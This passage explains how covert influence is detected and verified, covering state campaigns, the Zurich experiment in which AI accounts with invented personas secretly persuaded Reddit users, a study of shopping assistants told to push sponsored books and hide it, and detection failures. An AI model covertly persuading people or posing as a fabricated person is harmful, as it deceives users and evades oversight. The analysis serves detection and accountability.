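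India's government has a similar conflict of interest. It is spending $9 billion on a port, an airport and a city on Great Nicobar, another island whose Indigenous inhabitants it has a duty to protect (Khandekar and Nair (2026), in *It's one of the world's most isolated islands. Here come the bulldozers*). In 2018, a few months before Chau's landing, it dropped a special permit requirement for foreigners on 29 islands to encourage tourism. North Sentinel was one of them, although the tribal reserve law still closed it to visitors.

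### The case for controlled contact

Some anthropologists think governments should initiate contact. Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in Science in 2015 that small isolated populations are unlikely to survive in the long run, because loggers, miners and missionaries will reach them regardless of the law. They see the choice as one between accidental contact with no doctor present and planned contact with a medical team that stays. Hill has also argued that groups remain isolated mainly out of fear, and that many would want contact if they knew it was safe.

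Events in Brazil give the argument some support. On 16 November 2026, a group of isolated Awá approached a FUNAI post and a Guajajara village in the state of Maranhão (Ferreira (2026), *Indígenas isolados se aproximam de aldeia e governo fica em alerta*). *Quem são os awá, grupo indígena isolado que fez contato* (Oropeza (2026)) puts the group at about 20 people and also describes three Awá who had left the forest about eleven years earlier. Loggers had surrounded those three, and other Awá warned them that they would die if they stayed. The three had fallen ill with flu and tuberculosis and were too weak to hunt. Formally, they chose contact and nobody broke the 1987 policy, but without the loggers they would probably have stayed where they were.

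Opponents reply that governments have tried planned contact and it went badly. *A «halfway» policy*, a study of Brazil's treatment of recently contacted peoples, finds that earlier guidelines for the period after contact did not protect them from epidemics and massacres. Medicine has improved since then, but a contacted group may need doctors nearby for years, and the state that can't keep loggers out would have to send them. Oviedo and colleagues noted in 2021 that Brazil had not yet published the guide to emergency health planning that its 2018 rules required. Contact is also irreversible, and nobody can ask the group beforehand whether it agrees.

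The reply is strongest in places like the Javari Valley, where groups still have large, continuous forests and a guardian can block the main rivers. It is weaker where only fragments of forest remain between farms and roads, because the group may have no isolation left to protect. Even there, a government can keep doctors and vaccines ready in case a group comes out, without entering the forest to look for it. When the Awá appeared in November, the government set up a crisis team and called in health workers. The Awá accepted some food and went back into the forest. Nobody can check whether they have fallen ill unless someone follows them.

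## Covert influence campaigns by states

The sermon players in the Javari Valley were easy to trace to the ministry that made them. A covert influence operation is an organised attempt to change opinion while hiding who is behind it, so its many messages seem to come from someone else. A state that has promised not to persuade another country's people can break the promise in public without being caught, as long as nobody connects it to the accounts posting the messages.

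Investigators can't identify an operation by the opinions in its messages, because a real Hungarian voter and a fake one may criticise the same party in the same words. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes networks for using false identities together to mislead people, whatever they post. As with computer intrusions, investigators first work out which accounts belong together and then who runs them.

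### What connects the accounts

Accounts run by the same people often share infrastructure. A platform can record the internet address and browser behind a login, and if forty supposed strangers log in from one office, it has good reason to link them. Careful operators hide their real addresses by sending traffic through intermediary computers called proxies. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an Iranian network that used both proxies and clean devices. Outsiders can't see login records, but Facebook shows the countries from which people manage some pages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a news page with an editorial address in Argentina and managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan.

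Creation dates can also link accounts. That page was one of six fake Argentinian news outlets that all appeared on 14 and 15 October 2025. Operators can avoid such clusters by buying old accounts, which seem to be available. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan that it thinks someone was ageing for later use. But reusing an old page can also leave a trace. The page Kenya Watchtower was previously called Farmtown5, and a Russian network renamed several dormant pages at the same time, just before it began a campaign about Hungary's election.

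Identical posts from many accounts in quick succession suggest that a script is posting them. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found campaigns that still relied on copied text and concentrated retweeting, though the methods it describes are best at finding such crude campaigns. A language model can easily give every account its own wording. In one Russian case, an operator asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and six X accounts each posted one. OpenAI could connect the six accounts because it had the prompt, but someone who had only the tweets might have found no link.

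Awkward language can expose an author who claims to be local, and attempts to disguise AI text can introduce errors. Someone removed the em dashes from a ChatGPT article before a Ghanaian website published it, which garbled the text. Adverts also leave payment records. One network that posed as local media in Africa and France spent about $21,400 on adverts, mostly in US dollars, but so many people pay in dollars that the currency is weak evidence by itself.

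An AI company's logs may contain the operator's orders. One ChatGPT user pasted in Russian-language feedback from a manager on articles about African politics. Many of the articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a scholar who doesn't seem to exist. But the logs cover only what operators do with that company's models. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI might never have learned that the campaign went ahead if the user had edited the report by hand.

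Most of these signals have innocent explanations. Activists copy one another's slogans and post at agreed times, and many honest people use proxies. Researchers also struggle to measure the error rates of automatic detectors. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) scored its detector against campaigns that Twitter had already identified. If the detector finds a campaign that Twitter missed, the find counts as a false alarm, so the measured false-alarm rate is too high. Campaigns that both missed are left out of the score, which makes the detection probability look too high as well.

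### The International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute presented itself as a community of experts with a street address in Israel. It published a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia and criticised Western countries. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigators exposed the institute, starting from AI-generated social media posts.

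The first signs came from OpenAI's own logs. A group of ChatGPT users wrote their prompts in Russian and used VPNs, because the company doesn't allow access from Russia. They asked for comments, mostly in English, with wording that wouldn't suggest a Russian author. The investigators then found the generated text on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, where much of it promoted the institute. One user had also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for summaries of the channels in Russian.

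There was more evidence on the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, on migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. Another article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". "Svetofor" is Russian for "traffic light", the Germans' name for that coalition, so the article was probably a machine translation. The operators hadn't written it with ChatGPT. If they had, the mistake might not have appeared, but OpenAI would have had the article in its logs.

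Meta investigated after OpenAI shared information with it. It removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 pages and 8 Instagram accounts, and found links to people in Russia. Some accounts belonged to invented analysts who spoke to the camera in AI-generated videos. The network posed as an Israeli think tank but paid for its adverts, which cost about $6,400, mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzals.

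Together, these signals are strong evidence that people in Russia promoted the institute and hid their involvement. A freelancer in Russia might use a VPN to write advertising copy, and a lazy website owner might steal articles, but an honest institute would be very unlikely to produce all these signals at once. The signals also came from separate sources, including chat logs, a website and payment records.

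These findings are much weaker evidence about who ordered the work. OpenAI doesn't name a sponsor. It found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but couldn't determine how they were connected to the operators. If the Russian government had promised not to run such campaigns, it could still blame private individuals.

### An American campaign in the Philippines

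In June 2024, Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* revealed that the US military had secretly tried to turn Filipinos against Chinese medical aid. "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud," a senior officer said. Soldiers and contractors ran the campaign from an air force base in Tampa, Florida. At least 300 accounts on X, many posing as Filipinos, matched former officials' descriptions of the operation. Almost all were created in the summer of 2020, and they centred on a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". They called Chinese masks and test kits fake and spread fear of China's Sinovac vaccine, which would be the first available in the Philippines.

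The US military's covert anti-vaccine campaign ran from spring 2020 to mid-2021. In the summer of 2020, Facebook executives told the Pentagon that their staff had easily identified the fake accounts. The military asked the company to leave them up, because many were used for counterterrorism, and promised to stop spreading propaganda about COVID. It broke this abstention pledge. Facebook could see that the posts continued, so it complained to the Biden administration in early 2021. That spring, the National Security Council ordered the military to stop. Some anti-vaccine posts still appeared in April.

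X also investigated, using internet addresses and browser data to identify more than 150 fake accounts that the military's Central Command and its contractors ran from Tampa for a parallel campaign in Central Asia and the Middle East. In 2022 researchers at Stanford University publicly described some of the military's accounts as pro-Western bots. But the anti-vaccine campaign stayed secret until Reuters exposed it almost three years after it ended.

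Filipinos could read every post but had no login records to show who was behind them. Esperanza Cabral, a former health secretary, told Reuters she had known nothing about the operation. The briefing note for a Senate hearing on 25 June relied on Reuters for its account of the campaign (Philippine Senate, 2024). The foreign ministry was still asking the Pentagon for an explanation that day, according to Reuters' *Philippines seeking U.S. clarification on anti-vax propaganda operation* (2024).

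Reuters' *US admits to Philippines it made 'missteps' in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) reports that the Pentagon told the Philippines, in a document neither government published, that it had sent Filipinos messages questioning Sinovac's safety and efficacy. The Pentagon conceded "some missteps", said it had stopped posting about COVID vaccines and the origins of the virus in August 2021, and claimed that oversight had improved greatly since 2022. It admitted less in public. A spokesman, Pete Nguyen, acknowledged distributing content about the vaccine's safety and efficacy, but said an initial review had found that the military was not responsible for the "troubling" posts in the Reuters report. He wouldn't say whether contractors had handled the accounts behind them, so the denial could be literally true even if contractors wrote the posts for the military.

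The operation was not especially well hidden. A Pentagon audit found that the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, had used sloppy methods to conceal the accounts' origin, according to a person who knew about the review. Reuters also interviewed more than two dozen people, including current and former officials. If the contractor had been more careful, Filipinos would have had to depend almost entirely on insiders to learn of the operation. In February 2024, General Dynamics IT won a $493 million contract to continue its clandestine influence services.

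### Estimating the campaigns nobody found

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, recorded 540 incidents in 2025 of what it calls foreign information manipulation (EEAS, 2026). It attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China. It could not attribute the other 65%, but found signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks, so it would be wrong to assume that other states were responsible. Incidents involving AI rose from 41 in 2024 to 147 in 2025, or 27% of that year's total. Meta identified generative AI in every influence network it described in its August 2026 report.

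The number of recorded incidents depends heavily on where analysts look. About 88% of the roughly 43,000 pieces of content that the European External Action Service (EEAS) recorded were on X, partly because researchers can get data from it more easily than from most other platforms. The EEAS doesn't cover every region or language and doesn't claim that its sample is representative. It attributed no incidents to states other than Russia and China, so its figures don't show how common operations like the Pentagon's are.

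The overlap between two searchers' lists, which could help estimate how many hacking intrusions went unnoticed, can do the same for influence campaigns. Suppose that in one year platforms find 40 campaigns, outside researchers find 25, and 10 are on both lists. The platforms found 10 of the outsiders' 25, or 40%. If they found the same share of all campaigns, then:

estimated total = 40 × 25 / 10 = 100

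The two lists contain 55 different campaigns, so by this estimate both searchers missed 45. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. It assumes that every member of the population is equally likely to be caught, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. Even if that is true, an overlap of only ten makes the estimate imprecise. With a standard correction for small numbers, the 95% confidence interval for the total number of campaigns runs from about 60 to 130.

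Influence campaigns differ a great deal in how well their operators hide them. Suppose there are really 240, of which 40 are careless and 200 careful:

| Type of campaign | True number | Platforms find | Outsiders find | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 40 | 24 | 16 | 9.6 |
| Careful | 200 | 16 | 9 | 0.7 |
| Total | 240 | 40 | 25 | 10.3 |

The formula still gives about 100. Both searchers tend to find the same careless campaigns, so the overlap makes them look more thorough than they are. Campaigns that neither searcher could find would not change the lists, however many there were.

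Sharing information also makes the estimate too low. Meta found the Burke network after a tip from OpenAI, and OpenAI began investigating the operation behind Dr Godsin after a lead from Meta. If the outsiders found five of the ten campaigns that both groups found only because of tips from the platforms, then they found 20 without help, five of which the platforms also found. The estimate rises to 40 × 20 / 5 = 160.

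Other errors make the estimate too high. If platforms mostly search Facebook and outsiders mostly search X, their lists will overlap too little. The same happens if the two lists divide up campaigns differently. Meta, for example, now separates the long-running Russian operation Doppelganger from several offshoots, while an outsider might count them all as one campaign. The true number is still probably above 100, because the difference between careless and careful campaigns is likely to be large.

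An analyst also can't tell from the estimate when its assumptions have failed. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a three-list version on AI agents' actions, the true number of which was known. When records went missing independently, the 95% interval contained the true number in about 95% of trials. When the loss rate was a fifth higher for actions that one of the lists couldn't show, the interval contained the true number in only 19% of trials but was barely wider.

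### Looking for a change in opinion

Instead of looking for the operators, a verifier could look for their effect in opinion polls. To detect a shift δ in the share p of people who hold some view, each of two polls needs about this many respondents:

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

When half the population holds an opinion, detecting a shift of half a percentage point between two polls takes about 157,000 respondents in each. This assumes 95% confidence and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size if it is real. Two ordinary polls of 1,000 people each can reliably detect only a shift of about six points. Yet half a point among 50 million voters is 250,000 people, enough to decide a close election.

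Even a large poll wouldn't show what caused people's doubts about a vaccine. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated. But many Filipinos were already sceptical of vaccines because of concerns about a dengue vaccine introduced in 2016, and many distrusted China because of its conduct in the South China Sea. Reuters could not determine how much the American campaign had added to these doubts.

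Comparing people who saw a campaign with people who didn't is more informative. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) did this for the 2016 American election, using repeated surveys of 1,496 Twitter users linked to the posts in their feeds. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Exposure was highest among strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump, Russia's apparent favourite. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

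That is fairly good evidence against a large effect on Twitter users, but much weaker evidence against a small one. About 15 people, 1% of the respondents, accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts. If a campaign reaches 1% of a population and changes the minds of one in ten of them, overall opinion moves by a tenth of a percentage point, and detecting that shift would take two polls of almost four million respondents each.

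Platforms have better data on exposure. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* covers 49 networks that Meta removed, 36 of which were mainly financially motivated. The 49 networks reached 37 million Facebook users, and three networks accounted for about 80% of that reach. Among roughly 73,000 users who agreed to take part, exposure was associated with differences in outcomes such as beliefs about whether the election was legitimate. These differences largely disappeared once the researchers balanced the groups on users' characteristics before exposure.

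*Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election* (2026) reports large effects. Seeing pro-Europe posts raised the estimated probability that a user would later express a pro-Europe position by 22 percentage points. The figure for pro-Russia posts was 52 points, but few users had seen any. These results call for caution because people tend to follow accounts they already agree with, and the analysis may not have fully corrected for that. The analysis also wasn't limited to covert accounts.

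Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what each person sees. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of the TikTok app and had more than 8,500 Americans use it for four minutes. Some feeds contained videos by pro-China influencers, some contained Chinese state media, and others contained only unrelated videos. The influencers made people more favourable to China, by about 0.1 on a four-point scale for each extra minute watched. State media made people less favourable, at least when they were free to skip videos. Neither kind of video affected how many people signed a petition condemning the Chinese government over the Tiananmen incident.

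The group shown unrelated videos provides a baseline, which is missing outside the laboratory. But the experiment measured what such videos can do immediately after viewing, so it can't show how much real campaigns have changed American opinion or whether the effect lasts. The influencers also may not have been working for China, since this content can earn money by itself. Incerti and colleagues estimate that a typical account makes $400 to $800 a month from it.

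How far covert accounts affect what other people share is largely unexplored, according to *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026). CREST's *Disinformation*, an expert review, finds little direct evidence that influence operations have effects, but notes that almost nobody has studied them in conflict settings. It describes small, short-term effects on less prominent issues as possible.

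Both studies that found little effect concern American presidential elections, in which most voters hear a great deal from other sources and many have already made up their minds. Filipinos in 2020 had far less information about a new Chinese vaccine, and the campaign only had to make them hesitate. The American results are therefore a poor reason to assume that the campaign did no harm. Measuring the harm would require knowing who saw the posts, and Reuters could not establish even how many people saw them.

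## AI programs that persuaded people in secret

In two recent experiments, researchers knew exactly which messages an AI had written and who had received them, unlike outsiders who investigate covert campaigns. This makes it possible to ask how much of the influence people noticed.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

r/changemyview is a forum on the discussion site Reddit with almost four million members. A member posts an opinion, others argue against it, and if a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and Reddit requires users to follow each forum's rules, so anyone who opens an account has in effect promised not to run a hidden AI there. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich deliberately broke that promise to find out how well AI could persuade people who didn't know they were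 in an experiment.

The researchers' anonymous summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they generated the replies. Software first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned the rest to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI models received only the post. In the personalised condition, another model inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments, and the models writing the replies used these guesses. These two conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. In the third condition, a version of GPT-4o wrote the replies after further training on comments that had won deltas.

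For each post, the software produced 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content. One of the experiment's accounts then posted it after a random delay of 10 minutes to three hours, typically about 15 minutes.

Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* quotes a planned prompt that forbade the models to lie about facts but allowed them to "make up a persona". The accounts' personas included a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

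Over four months, 34 accounts posted 1,783 comments, which earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder, a rate of 7.7%. The researchers' summary gives higher success rates of 18.0% for personalised replies, 16.8% for generic ones and 9.0% for the model trained on winning comments, compared with 2.7% for human replies. Those rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts had answered by then, because the researchers excluded posts that were later missing from the forum. If people whose minds hadn't changed were more likely to delete their posts, leaving out those posts made the AI look more persuasive than it was.

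Even 7.7% is almost three times the human rate. But Willison points out that this may be partly because debaters who can invent a personal history, whether human or AI, do better than those who stick to the truth. A delta also shows only that someone said at the time that their view had changed, and nobody checked whether the new opinion lasted.

### What the members noticed

The researchers say in their summary that users "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the forum's rules discourage members from accusing one another of being fake. When the moderators posted an announcement about the experiment, they had to explain that Rule 3 did not stop people from discussing the AI accounts there (CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*).

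At least one member, Logan MacGregor, came across the same account in several discussions and concluded that it was a bot, perhaps one run by a foreign government. MacGregor, who later became a moderator, says in Community Signal's *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment* that he didn't report it. The researchers could count only the suspicions that people voiced, so they couldn't know how many others had been suspicious but kept quiet.

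The moderators learned of the experiment on 17 March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them as planned. MacGregor says the forum receives tens of thousands of comments a day and its queue of reported comments was already too long, so he isn't sure the moderators could have dealt with a report. A survey of members wouldn't have found the effect either. If each delta came from a different person, the experiment changed the mind of about one member in 28,000.

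After the disclosure, the moderators checked the accounts on the researchers' list and found that they were posting AI comments. This didn't show that the list was complete. MacGregor believed it was complete because the researchers had answered questions quickly and shared their ethics documents. That seems reasonable for academics who had chosen to confess, but it would be a poor reason to trust a list from an operator who had been caught.

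The public record is incomplete. Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, found 1,532 comments from 33 accounts in it. Another 251 comments and one account are missing, and they don't explain why. The missing comments were most likely deleted. Hundreds of the comments disappeared from Reddit overnight after the story broke, according to *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, Administrata's repost of a 404 Media news report. If all of one account's comments were deleted, that account would be missing from the archive too.

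### The 21 accounts that Reddit caught

The researchers said that Reddit's automated spam filters had "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from everyone else without telling the account holders. The moderators' notice supports this number, since it names 13 accounts that were still active and says that Reddit had already removed the rest. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) quotes Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, as saying that the company had been able to "detect many of these fake accounts".

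The filters caught 62% of the accounts, but Reddit did not discover the experiment. Lee said the company learned of it only afterwards, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The filters may have reacted to new accounts that posted too regularly or shared an internet address, signals that platforms also use to find networks of coordinated accounts. Nothing published suggests that they detected AI writing or persuasion. Reddit also hasn't said how many comments each account posted before its ban, or how many honest newcomers the same filters hide. Without that false alarm rate, we can't tell much from the 62% about how suspicious Reddit should be of an account its filters have flagged.

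The bans may still have limited the experiment's influence. Jaidka and Ahmed cite public totals of 6 to 12 deltas per account. Those totals can't cover all 34 accounts, which together would have earned at least 204 deltas, more than the experiment's 137. They do fit the 13 accounts that weren't banned, which would have earned between 78 and 156. If so, those 13 accounts earned more than half of the experiment's deltas.

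### A pattern that can't identify a comment

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the rhetoric of every comment in the archive. The model labeled 74.8% of the comments as appealing to outside authority, such as laws or research, and 93.3% as expressing disagreement. In earlier studies of human comments on the forum, most contained no claim to authority, those that did relied mainly on personal experience, and agreement was about as common as disagreement.

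The forum's rules may partly explain the disagreement figure, because they require every direct reply to a post to challenge it in some way. Jaidka and Ahmed also took their human figures from other studies, and they say that comparing human and AI comments in the same threads is still a priority. But the difference in the use of outside authority is large enough that some of it is probably real.

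A moderator still couldn't have used this pattern to pick out the AI comments. Suppose the forum received 20,000 comments a day, or 2.4 million in four months, and that one in five human comments cited an outside source. About 1,330 AI comments and 480,000 human comments would then have cited one, so only about one in 360 of the comments with a source would have come from the experiment. Jaidka and Ahmed could see the pattern because they already knew which comments to group together.

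Whole accounts are easier to judge than single comments. The average account in the archive posted about 46 comments, of which roughly 35 would appeal to outside authority, compared with 9 for a typical person under the same assumption. Some people cite sources in almost everything they write, but an account like that would at least deserve a closer look. MacGregor became suspicious after seeing one account in several discussions. But an account has already done much of its persuading by its 46th comment, and an operator can spread the comments over more accounts. Reddit has also made this check harder by letting users hide their posting history. Moderators have seen bot farms take advantage of this, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21*.

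### Software that looks for AI text

Detection software has much the same problem with false alarms. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that an older detector flagged 1.7% of 59,947 Reddit posts. Some of the flagged posts may have come from AI, but if people wrote them all, the same error rate would produce about 41,000 false alarms among 2.4 million comments. Even if the detector caught all 1,783 AI comments, it would be wrong about 23 of every 24 comments it flagged. It may also wrongly flag autistic people more often, since it flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by others.

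*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a newer detector, Fast-DetectGPT, could reliably recognise only GPT-4o's writing in Reddit comments. GPT-4o wrote only some of the Zurich replies. The paper also applied the detector to 223,775 comments and found that machine-written comments had not increased faster in forums where people seek information than in other forums. Detection errors matter less for this comparison as long as they are about equally common in both groups of forums. But the comparison would not reveal a small campaign within one forum.

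People may be better at detecting AI-generated media when they work together, at least with pictures and sound. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studied 7,945 posts from another Reddit forum, r/RealOrAI, where members submit images, videos and audio clips, and anyone who calls one AI-generated has to give a reason. But a group can only examine an item after someone has openly doubted it, and the rules of r/changemyview discouraged open doubt.

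### The defence and the objections

The researchers argued that the danger of AI persuasion was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule, and that people who knew about the experiment would not have behaved naturally. They also said that members of this forum ask for arguments against their views and that a person had reviewed every comment.

Critics objected mainly that nobody had consented. The prompt given to the models falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The moderators also said that the ethics commission had approved "values based arguments", but that the researchers had then switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. An interviewee in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) thought posing as a trauma therapist would probably have ruled out treating the study as low-risk. The information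 scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication. The researchers later apologised and decided not to publish.

Critics also pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion using recruited testers and a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. That method avoids deceiving anyone, but it can't show whether members of a live forum would notice an AI account. A forum could test this with its members' consent by announcing that some accounts would be AI at some point in the coming year. Members would probably be more alert than usual, so the test would overestimate how likely they normally are to notice.

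### How much AI can change people's minds

Trials with willing participants suggest that AI can persuade people who know they are talking to an AI. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested such conversations about the 2024 American presidential election and other campaigns. A commentary on this work, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimates that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point and suggests that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale". That comparison may overstate the chatbots' advantage, because a paid participant spends several minutes on a conversation, while many voters ignore an advert.

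In one of the two trials in Walter's *Using AI persuasion to reduce political polarization*, conversations with a chatbot reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points, and the effect was still present a month later. The shift in values that Rahman and colleagues measured faded much sooner. In an experiment with 1,968 people, GPT-4 weakened political attitudes but did not strengthen them (*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*). If this holds more widely, an agent that aims only to make a population hesitate, as the Pentagon did with the Chinese vaccine, has the easier task.

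An AI may not need to know much about the person it is persuading. In the Zurich experiment, personalised replies did barely better than generic ones, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, reports that in two large trials, including the one by Lin and colleagues, the chatbots were persuasive because of the amount of information they supplied, some of it false, and not because of tailoring. But Jaidka and Ahmed describe an earlier debate experiment in which the AI's advantage over human opponents shrank when it had no personal information. If tailoring is unnecessary, an agent could keep a promise not to watch people and still persuade them.

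### A shopping assistant with a hidden sponsor

The second experiment measured what people noticed much better, because the researchers asked them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) invited 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue and receive it afterwards. They made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so people with no preference for those books would choose one about 20% of the time.

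Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. The others talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and had one of four sets of instructions. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The last column gives the average score for everyone in the group.

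| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

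Changing the order of the books had little effect, but persuasion nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The warning and labels helped people spot the promoted books but did not significantly reduce how often people chose them. So a promise to disclose influence, even if kept, may protect people much less than a promise not to influence them.

Only 22.3% of the people whom the assistant tried to persuade reported any bias, and this fell to 14.6% when it also had instructions to hide its aim. Those who noticed usually identified the right books. But hiding also cut the sponsor's gain over the search page from 38.8 percentage points to 18.3, so even a small risk of discovery might be useful if it made an agent hold back.

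One shopper's complaint is very weak evidence. The published scores imply that roughly 10% to 12% of people in the first two groups also reported bias, although nobody had tried to persuade them. If a verifier starts with a 20% suspicion that an assistant is secretly persuading people, one report of bias raises it only to about 25%.

The participants also seemed content with their choices. They could swap their book for a dollar, and those whom the assistant had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. A verifier who relied on complaints or regrets would have missed most of the influence. But people may have cared little which book they got, so they might react differently to hidden steering in a choice of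 doctor or candidate.

A verifier who knew which books were sponsored could detect the steering with a small sample. With the same 95% confidence and 80% power as in the polling example, about 100 shoppers with the secretive assistant and 100 with the search page would be enough to detect the difference between 40.7% and 22.4%. Without a list of the sponsored books, the verifier would have to compare every publisher, author and genre, and some would appear to be favoured by chance. The list is in the assistant's instructions, which the company running it controls. Unless the company shares them, an outsider would have to audit the model itself to look for the hidden aim.

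## Cloud AI services that promise not to read users' data

A phone can run a small AI model, but it sends harder requests to larger models in data centres. Those models need the text in readable form, so the company that runs the servers could normally read it, and users would find no trace if it copied their messages. Apple, Google and Meta each offer a cloud AI service and pledge not to read the data users send to it. Google pledges in *Private AI Compute* that personal data is "not accessible to anyone else, not even Google".

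Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out that when a cloud service says it doesn't log certain data, researchers generally can't verify this. A new version of the software could start logging without anyone outside noticing, and an administrator repairing a crashed server might copy users' data by accident. The three companies have therefore tried to build services that make reading the data technically difficult, even for themselves, and that let outsiders confirm at least some of these protections. Apple announced its version, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), in 2024.

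### How a phone decides which server to trust

The check starts with a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 256 bits, whether the file is one word or a whole operating system. Changing a single letter gives a completely different hash, and unless someone finds a weakness in the method, nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. Two people who get the same hash can therefore be confident that they have the same file.

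When a server starts, its hardware calculates the hash of the software it is loading and signs it with a secret key inside the chip, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The phone can check the signature against public keys it already trusts to confirm that a genuine chip produced the statement. In WhatsApp's version, described in Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the phone also sends a fresh random number for the server to include, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation.

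An attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. Apple therefore puts the hash of every approved version on a public list that allows entries to be added but not removed. It also publishes the software, so researchers can study it and calculate the hash themselves. The phone sends a request only if the server's attested hash is on the list, and it encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can decrypt it.

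Suppose an engineer at Apple adds a line of code that copies every request to another computer. The altered software has a new hash, and phones won't use the server unless Apple lists that hash. If Apple lists it, researchers will expect to see the software and may find the extra line.

Outside researchers may find a problem late, because Apple gives itself up to 90 days to publish software after listing the software's hash. Until then, phones may send requests to software that nobody outside Apple has examined. But because the hash is already public, Apple can't later publish a clean version and pretend its servers were running it.

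### Twenty hashes for a million entries

The list would be of little use if the operator could quietly rewrite it. The usual protection is a hash tree. A computer hashes each entry, joins the results in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. For four entries A, B, C and D, with H as the hash function:

root = H( H( H(A), H(B) ), H( H(C), H(D) ) )

To prove that C is on the list, the operator supplies H(D) and the combined hash of A and B. The phone calculates H(C), combines it with H(D), combines the result with the other hash it received, and checks that the final result matches the root. The proof needs two hashes for a list of four entries, and each doubling of the list adds one more, so a list of a million entries (about 2^20) needs about 20. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes, so a phone can check that an entry is on a very long list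 without downloading the list.

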